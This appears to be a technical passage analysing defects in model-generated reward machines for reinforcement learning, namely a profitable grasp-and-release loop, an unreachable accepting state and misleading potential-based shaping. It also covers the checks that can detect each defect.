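ARM-FM, by Creus Castanver and colleagues, doesn't use the exact form. It relies on its Proposition 1, the guarantee described earlier, which requires that no loop has a positive total reward and that the final reward is greater than anything an unfinished run could collect. The paper calls zero-sum loops "potential-based" in structure, but the sums leave out discounting, as the two routes in the corridor show. The conditions do rule out the gross failure of an agent repeating a loop because each round earns reward. With zero-sum loops and a starting score of 0, the rewards for lost and regained progress can never total more than the highest score the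 agent reaches.

The paper states that all its machines meet the conditions. In its example, UnlockPickup, losing the key subtracts the 0.1 reward earned by finding it. That machine isn't among the six in the appendix, although the line quoted for it, `(u1, lost_y_key) -> u0`, appears in the machine for UnlockToUnlock. The rewards around the printed loops add up as follows.

| Machine | Lost progress | Machine moves | Earned on the way | Taken back | Net per loop |
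|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | key | u1 → u0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| UnlockToUnlock | yellow key | u1 → u0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| UnlockToUnlock | red key | u3 → u2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | key | u2 → u1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Meta-World | nearness to the object | u1 → u0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Meta-World | grip on the object | u2 → u0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| Meta-World | nearness to the goal | u3 → u2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

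The KeyCorridor and Craftium machines have no return transitions, so they have no loops. The Meta-World machine breaks both conditions, though it would meet the second without its loop. Its rewards before the end add up to 1.40, less than the final reward of 1.50, but one extra round of the loop raises the earlier total to 1.60.

### Grasp, release, repeat

The arm earns 0.20 for coming near the object and 0.40 for grasping it. When the arm lets go, the machine returns to u0 and subtracts only 0.40. The gripper is still next to the object, so `near_object` is true at the next step and the arm earns the 0.20 again.

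Here the transition goes to the wrong state for its penalty. A release undoes the grasp but not the approach, so the machine should return to u1:

```
(u2, not_grasp_success) -> u1
(u2, not_grasp_success, u1) -> -0.40
```

The rewards in the loop between u1 and u2 then sum to zero. If the object rolls away, the existing transition from u1 to u0 subtracts the other 0.20. Keeping the transition to u0 and raising the penalty to 0.60 would also make the rewards cancel out. The model probably matched the penalty to the direct transition from u0 to u2, which gives 0.40 and overlaps with the transition for approaching.

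Suppose each of the three events takes one step. At γ = 0.99 the endless loop is worth

(0.2 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.99² − 0.4 × 0.99³) / (1 − 0.99³) = 6.80.

The fastest success takes four steps (approach, grasp, object near the goal, success) and earns a discounted reward of 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.99² + 0.8 × 0.99³ + 1.5 × 0.99⁴ = 2.81. On the machine's reward alone, the best behaviour is to grasp and release the object for ever. Under exact shaping with scores of 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.4 for the first four states, the same loop would earn 0.

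A real gripper takes longer to close and open, and a slower loop earns less reward. The next table assumes that the approach and the grasp take one step each, and that in a longer loop the arm holds the object before letting go. The last column adds a single reward of 1, which the environment gives at success, when the episode ends.

| Steps to finish the task | Value of finishing, machine only | Longest loop that beats finishing, machine only | Longest loop that beats finishing, with the environment's reward |
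|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.81 | 8 steps | 5 steps |
| 20 | 2.48 | 9 steps | 6 steps |
| 50 | 1.99 | 12 steps | 9 steps |
| 100 | 1.43 | 20 steps | 14 steps |

Even against the fastest finish, the loop has to take nine steps before finishing is better. Carrying the object a long way makes the loop more attractive. The environment's reward narrows the range, but a three-step loop is still better than finishing in every row.

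The comparison reverses if the environment keeps rewarding success. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a sparse version of Meta-World that gives a reward of 1 when the success criterion is true and 0 otherwise. If the episode continues and the arm keeps the object in place, the agent receives that reward at every step. Five such steps are enough to make the four-step finish worth more than looping forever, and an unlimited number would add 96. Creus Castanver and colleagues say they replaced the benchmark's dense reward with a sparse one, but they don't say whether success ends the episode.

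A faulty label can trigger the same loop without the arm moving. If `not_grasp_success` comes out true for one step while the gripper still holds the object, the machine drops to u0 and deducts 0.40. With the transitions in their printed order, it then adds 0.20 and 0.40 on the next two steps, for a net gain of 0.20. Parac and colleagues reduce the effect of noisy labels by tracking a probability for each machine state. They apply potential-based shaping to the whole distribution, so the extra reward follows the change in estimated progress, and the amount deducted for a false alarm is restored when later labels contradict it.

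### Why the robot arm learned anyway

The agents did well despite the loop. Creus Castanver and colleagues trained on five Meta-World tasks: assembling a nut and peg, moving a puck between bins, placing a puck at a goal, placing one on a shelf, and pushing a box with a stick. In most tasks, the agent with the machine succeeded more often than one with only the sparse reward. More careful tuning led to a high success rate on the shelf task. Adding a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations improved results in most of the tasks.

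Several things could explain this. The environment may have rewarded the arm for every step of success, in which case the loop was never the best behaviour. Closing and opening the gripper may have taken too long for the loop to be worthwhile. A learning agent may also not find the loop, since it has to discover that losing the object lowers its reward by 0.40 immediately but leads to a gain of 0.60 over the next two steps. The paper doesn't print the Meta-World labelling code, so readers can't work out how many steps one round of the loop takes.

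The printed machine may also differ from the one that ran, because a person rescaled its rewards to stop the arm from grasping the object without moving it to its target. If the printed values are the original ones, the loop may have contributed to that problem, since an arm that keeps grasping and releasing an object doesn't move it to the target. If they are the corrected values, the correction left the loop in place. The paper says that its appendix shows all the machines used, which suggests that the values are the corrected ones. But the rewards printed for Craftium can't be the ones its agent trained on, so the appendix isn't a reliable record.

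A program can catch this defect before training. It adds up the rewards along one path to give each state a total, then checks whether the reward on every other transition equals the end state's total minus the start state's. In the Meta-World machine, u0 has a total of 0 and u2 a total of 0.60, so the release should subtract 0.60 and the direct grasp should add 0.60. Both lines use 0.40. The check needs no reference machine or map, but it doesn't cover discounting, which requires the rewards to follow the exact formula.

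## Accepting states the agent cannot reach

A machine can give sensible rewards for progress and still have an accepting state that no behaviour leads to. It then rejects or ignores every successful trace, the most extreme form of under-acceptance. Sometimes the machine's graph has no path to the accepting state. In other cases a path exists, but a guard on it requires something that never happens in the environment.

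### A missing path and an impossible guard

Deleting one line, `(uWI, bench) -> uA`, from the reference machine for the wood-and-iron task leaves no path to uA. When the agent brings both items to the workbench, the else rule keeps the machine in uWI. The table is still complete and deterministic, but a program that follows every transition from u0 visits only u0, uW, uI, uWI and uR. A misspelled state name in that line has the same effect.

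An impossible guard is harder to see. Suppose a model writes a chain that starts with the iron, and describes the second step as having both items:

```
(u0, iron) -> uI
(uI, wood_and_iron) -> uWI
(uWI, bench) -> uA
```

The event `wood_and_iron` is true when the propositions wood and iron are both true. If they mean "the agent is carrying wood" and "the agent is carrying iron", the chain works in both corridors. But in the example task, they mean that the agent is standing on the item's cell. The iron is at cell 2 and the wood at cell 8, so the agent would have to stand on both cells at once to satisfy the guard. The graph is the same under both meanings, so a search finds uA in three transitions either way.

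Checking the guard as a logical formula doesn't catch this error either. The check would reject "wood and not wood", which no set of propositions satisfies, but it would accept "wood and iron", which 4 of the 16 sets satisfy. To catch the error, the checker also needs a rule stating that no cell holds two things.

Some guards can be satisfied on their own but not at the point where the machine checks them, as when a fixed order requires iron after the only piece has vanished. Others require something that the map doesn't contain, such as the goal tile in GPT-4o's unused function for KeyCorridor.

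The map can also make an accepting state unreachable. If lava filled cell 9 of Layout 1 and there were no way around it, the reference machine would never reach uA, which would be correct. *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Soft Constraints* (2021) calls a task infeasible if every policy has probability 0 of satisfying it. In its example, a robot has to keep returning to two regions, and the automaton is correct, but obstacles surround a region the robot would need to enter. *Learning Minimally-Violating Continuous Control for Infeasible Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) trains a controller to violate such tasks as little as possible. An unreachable accepting state is therefore a defect of the generated machine only if the reference machine can accept on the same map.

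### The Craftium machine

The machine that Creus Castanyer and colleagues give for Craftium has a broken graph and a fault in its rewards. Its last transition, for mining the diamond, leads to u4, a state that is never declared. Every declared state has a transition to another state, so none of them can be the end of the task. A program that reads only the declared states finds no accepting state. If the program instead creates any state that appears in a transition, the machine reaches u4 after four events.

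The reward lines name a starting state, an event and a next state. All four name u0 and u1.

| Event | Transition in the machine | Transition named in the reward line | Reward, read literally | Reward, looked up by event alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wood | u0 → u1 | u0 → u1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| stone | u1 → u2 | u0 → u1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| iron | u2 → u3 | u0 → u1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| diamond | u3 → u4 | u0 → u1 | 0 | 1.25 |
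| Total | | | 0.25 | 2.75 |

The agents learned the whole sequence, although the literal reading gives them no reward after the wood. One explanation is that the program looked up rewards by event name and ignored the states, which gives the last column. Another is that the printed version contains an error that the version used in training did not. The published training algorithm, written for a different learner, looks up the reward by the present state and the event. Under that rule, the printed lines would still give no reward for the stone on a normal run, because the machine is already in u1 when the agent gets it. If the agent could get stone before wood, the machine would stay in u0 and give 0.50 for every further stone, but the task seems to rule this out because the agent has to gather the materials in order.

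The literal machine seems unlikely to have been enough, even though the environment adds its own reward for the diamond and the agent still receives a text instruction for each machine state. With the diamond reward alone, the baseline agent made almost no progress. If the diamond takes another 500 steps after the wood, a reward of 1 for it is worth only 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.0066 when the agent collects the wood. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also tested instructions without machine rewards, on XLand-MiniGrid tasks, and found that they gave a weak signal that degraded quickly as the number of tasks grew.

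The undeclared state could easily have gone unnoticed in training, because the agent needs an instruction for u4 only if the episode continues after the diamond.

The paper argues that the Craftium machine satisfies Proposition 1, its guarantee about the best policy, because the machine has no cycles, but this covers only the condition on loops. The condition on the final reward fails even with the rewards in their intended places, because the earlier ones add up to 1.50 and the diamond gives 1.25. As in KeyCorridor, this alone does no harm. The literal version fails the condition more seriously, because it gives 0.25 before the end and 0 at the end.

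### What the agent learns instead

If the agent's only reward comes at the unreachable accepting state, every policy earns zero. A Q-learning agent whose estimates start at zero updates each of them towards 0 + γ × 0, so the estimates never change and the agent keeps acting at random.

A flat reward curve doesn't prove that the accepting state is out of reach, though. Li and colleagues trained agents in DrawerWorld, a simulated robot set-up with two drawers and three boxes, on machines that the agents could complete. Without extra guidance, the agents scored 0 on all three tasks because random movements almost never open a drawer or lift a box. With guidance towards each guard, they learned, for example, to lift the red box and hold it.

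Intermediate rewards make the learning curve rise even when the agent cannot reach an accepting state. The agent collects the rewards it can reach as early as possible, and after that its behaviour is arbitrary. If the literal Craftium machine were the only source of reward, the agent would learn to fetch wood.

A worked example in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng, 2024) shows that partial progress can be attractive even when the agent could finish the task. An agent has 25 steps to collect an orange and a blue flag in any order, without touching a yellow one. The example compares three behaviours under two reward schemes at γ = 0.9. One scheme gives a reward of 1 for each flag. The other scales that reward down and adds a penalty for every step on which the machine's state stays the same.

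| Behaviour | Outcome | Reward for progress | Progress and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue flag in 10 steps, then too far from the orange one | half done | 0.39 | −1.15 |
| Orange flag in 16 steps, blue flag 4 steps later | done | 0.34 | −1.33 |
| Yellow flag in 5 steps | failed, episode ends | 0 | −0.69 |

Neither scheme makes finishing the best choice. A higher discount factor would help the progress reward in this case. At γ = 0.99, finishing is worth 1.69 and stopping halfway is worth 0.91. If the agent could not reach the accepting state, the middle row would not exist at any discount factor.

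The penalty column shows the other danger, which is that the agent tries to end the episode early. In Layout 3, where lava lies on the straight route, an agent with the reference machine and a step penalty of 0.1 goes around the lava, because the safe route totals −0.238 and walking into the lava totals −0.310. If the last guard can never hold, the agent can no longer end the episode by succeeding, and a long episode totals −0.9. Walking into the lava still totals −0.310, so the agent does that. Preventing this would require a penalty above 0.9 for entering uR, although the correct machine needed none. An engineer who sees the agent walk into the lava could easily blame the lava rule, when the fault is in the workbench guard.

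An unreachable accepting state does less damage when the automaton's reward is added to the environment's reward, because the environment still rewards real success. The agent then does about as well as it would without the automaton, except that any intermediate rewards may help or mislead it. When the automaton is used only as a hint, the error lasts until the agent first succeeds, because that success contradicts the automaton.

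### Shaping from a machine that cannot accept

Designers often add potential-based shaping to help the agent through long stretches without reward. A common way to choose the scores is value iteration over the machine's own states, the method by which Camacho and colleagues find the best value from each state when every transition is available. Parac, Ardon and colleagues use the formula

v(u) = max γₘ (r + v(u′))

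where the maximum is over the transitions out of u, r is the reward on the transition and u′ the state it leads to. Terminal states keep the value 0. The discount factor γₘ applies once per transition and should be lower than the agent's own γ, since one transition takes many steps.

Take the chain iron, wood, workbench, with a reward of 1 at the end and γₘ = 0.9. All values start at 0. In the first round, uWI gets 0.9 × (1 + 0) = 0.9. In the second, uI gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In the third, u0 gets 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, or about 0.73. After that nothing changes. (Camacho and colleagues don't discount the reward on the transition itself, so their version gives 1, 0.9 and 0.81.) Three faulty versions of the chain give these values:

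| State | Correct chain | Workbench line missing | Wood line missing | Wood line needs both items at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 | 0.729 |
| uI | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| uWI | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If an error in the automaton cuts a state off from acceptance, the agent gets no guidance in that state. With the wood line missing, uWI keeps its value, but the agent never reaches it. In u0 and uI, the shaping reward is 0 whatever the agent does.

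The impossible guard leaves the values unchanged because value iteration uses the transitions without checking whether the agent can trigger them. With γ = 0.99 for the agent, picking up the iron gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0.073. Shaping therefore encourages the agent to enter uI, where it can only search for an event that never occurs.

In theory, this incentive is temporary. The agent loses 0.0081 for each further step in uI, so nine steps cancel the bonus, and over an endless episode every policy gets the same total. In practice, episodes stop at a time limit. If the training program doesn't set the final state's score to zero at that point, ending in uI is worth more than ending in u0. With a limit of 100 steps, the difference is 0.99¹⁰⁰ × (0.81 − 0.729) = 0.03. With no other reward, this is enough to teach the agent to fetch the iron and stop there.

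Camacho and colleagues negate the scores, which reverses the signs. At γ = 0.9, the agent earns 0.09 for every step it waits in uI, so its reward curve looks good even though the machine never accepts.

An impossible guard can distort shaping even in a correct machine. The full version of the reference table, which covers cells that hold two things, has a transition from u0 straight to uWI for an agent that finds wood and iron together. That transition never fires on a map where each cell holds one thing. Value iteration still includes it, which raises the value of u0 from 0.729 to 0.81, the same as uW and uI. Picking up the first item then earns a shaping reward of −0.008 instead of 0.073. The best policy is still correct, but the shaping no longer rewards its first step.

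Kwon and colleagues measure distance to acceptance instead of value. They give every state without a path to acceptance the same large distance, the number of propositions times the number of states, so moving between such states earns nothing. For other states, the length of a transition is log₂(2ⁿ/m), where n is the number of propositions and m is how many of the 2ⁿ sets of propositions trigger it. In the wood-and-iron task, 8 of the 16 sets contain wood, so an ordinary wood pickup has length 1. Four sets contain both wood and iron, so picking up both at once has length 2, even though it can never happen.

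### Guidance towards a guard

Scores based on the machine's state alone don't change while the agent walks from one item to the next. Li and colleagues therefore also estimate how close the agent is to satisfying the next guard. Their estimate for an environment state s and machine state u is

V(s, u) ≈ max V_φ(s) × (r + γ v(u′))

where φ is the guard on a transition and V_φ(s) is the value of reaching a place where φ holds, for a reward of 1. In principle this allows for impossible guards. If V_φ were exact, it would be 0 everywhere for a guard that can't hold, and the pull in uI would disappear. The pull from u0 towards the iron would remain, because v(uI) still comes from the machine alone.

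Learning V_φ separately for every possible guard would take far too many models, though. Li and colleagues learn one function for each proposition and one for its negation, and for "A and B" they take the smaller of the two values. The rule works badly for an impossible pair. In Layout 1 with γ = 0.9, the agent's estimates for standing on wood and iron at once would be:

| Cell | Closeness to iron (cell 2) | Closeness to wood (cell 8) | Estimate for both at once |
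|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 5 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| 8 | 0.531 | 1 | 0.531 |

The correct value is 0 in every cell, but the estimate is highest at cell 5, an empty part of the corridor halfway between the items. An agent that follows the estimate leaves the iron and stops there.

The rule can also mislead when the guard is possible. An agent between a red circle and a green triangle is close to something red and close to a triangle, but it may be far from the red triangle it needs. Parac, Ardon and colleagues use the same rule with progress estimates from a vision-language model. In their grid world, adding these estimates sped up early learning on some tasks, but not on the six-object task or the one that forbids triangles. They attribute the lack of benefit to the rule overestimating progress.

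### What each check can detect

A graph search finds missing paths and undeclared states in a fraction of a second, but it needs the intended accepting state as input, and ARM-FM's text format doesn't mark one. ARM-FM's critic is prompted to look for unreachable states, yet the printed Craftium machine still has an undeclared state, u4. The graph alone doesn't show whether a guard can ever be satisfied.

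Random rollouts, in which an agent acts at random while the machine runs, can prove that the accepting state is reachable with a single acceptance. A lack of acceptances is informative only if a correct machine would probably have accepted by then. In Layout 1, an agent moving at random passes both items and reaches the workbench within 200 steps in about 89% of episodes. With the reference machine, five episodes in a row without acceptance would happen about once in 75,000 tries, so that result is strong evidence of a fault in the machine being tested. In Craftium, random play would almost never produce a diamond, so even thousands of failed episodes would not be evidence of a fault.

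A model checker explores every combination of environment state and machine state that the agent can reach, so it detects both broken graphs and impossible guards. The corridors have only 11 cells × 6 machine states = 66 combinations. *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a similar calculation to measure how many transitions separate each combination from an accepting one. A finite distance means that a route exists. The checker needs an exact model of how the environment responds to each action, which is available for a grid world but not for a robot that relies on camera images. Its result applies only to the map it was given.
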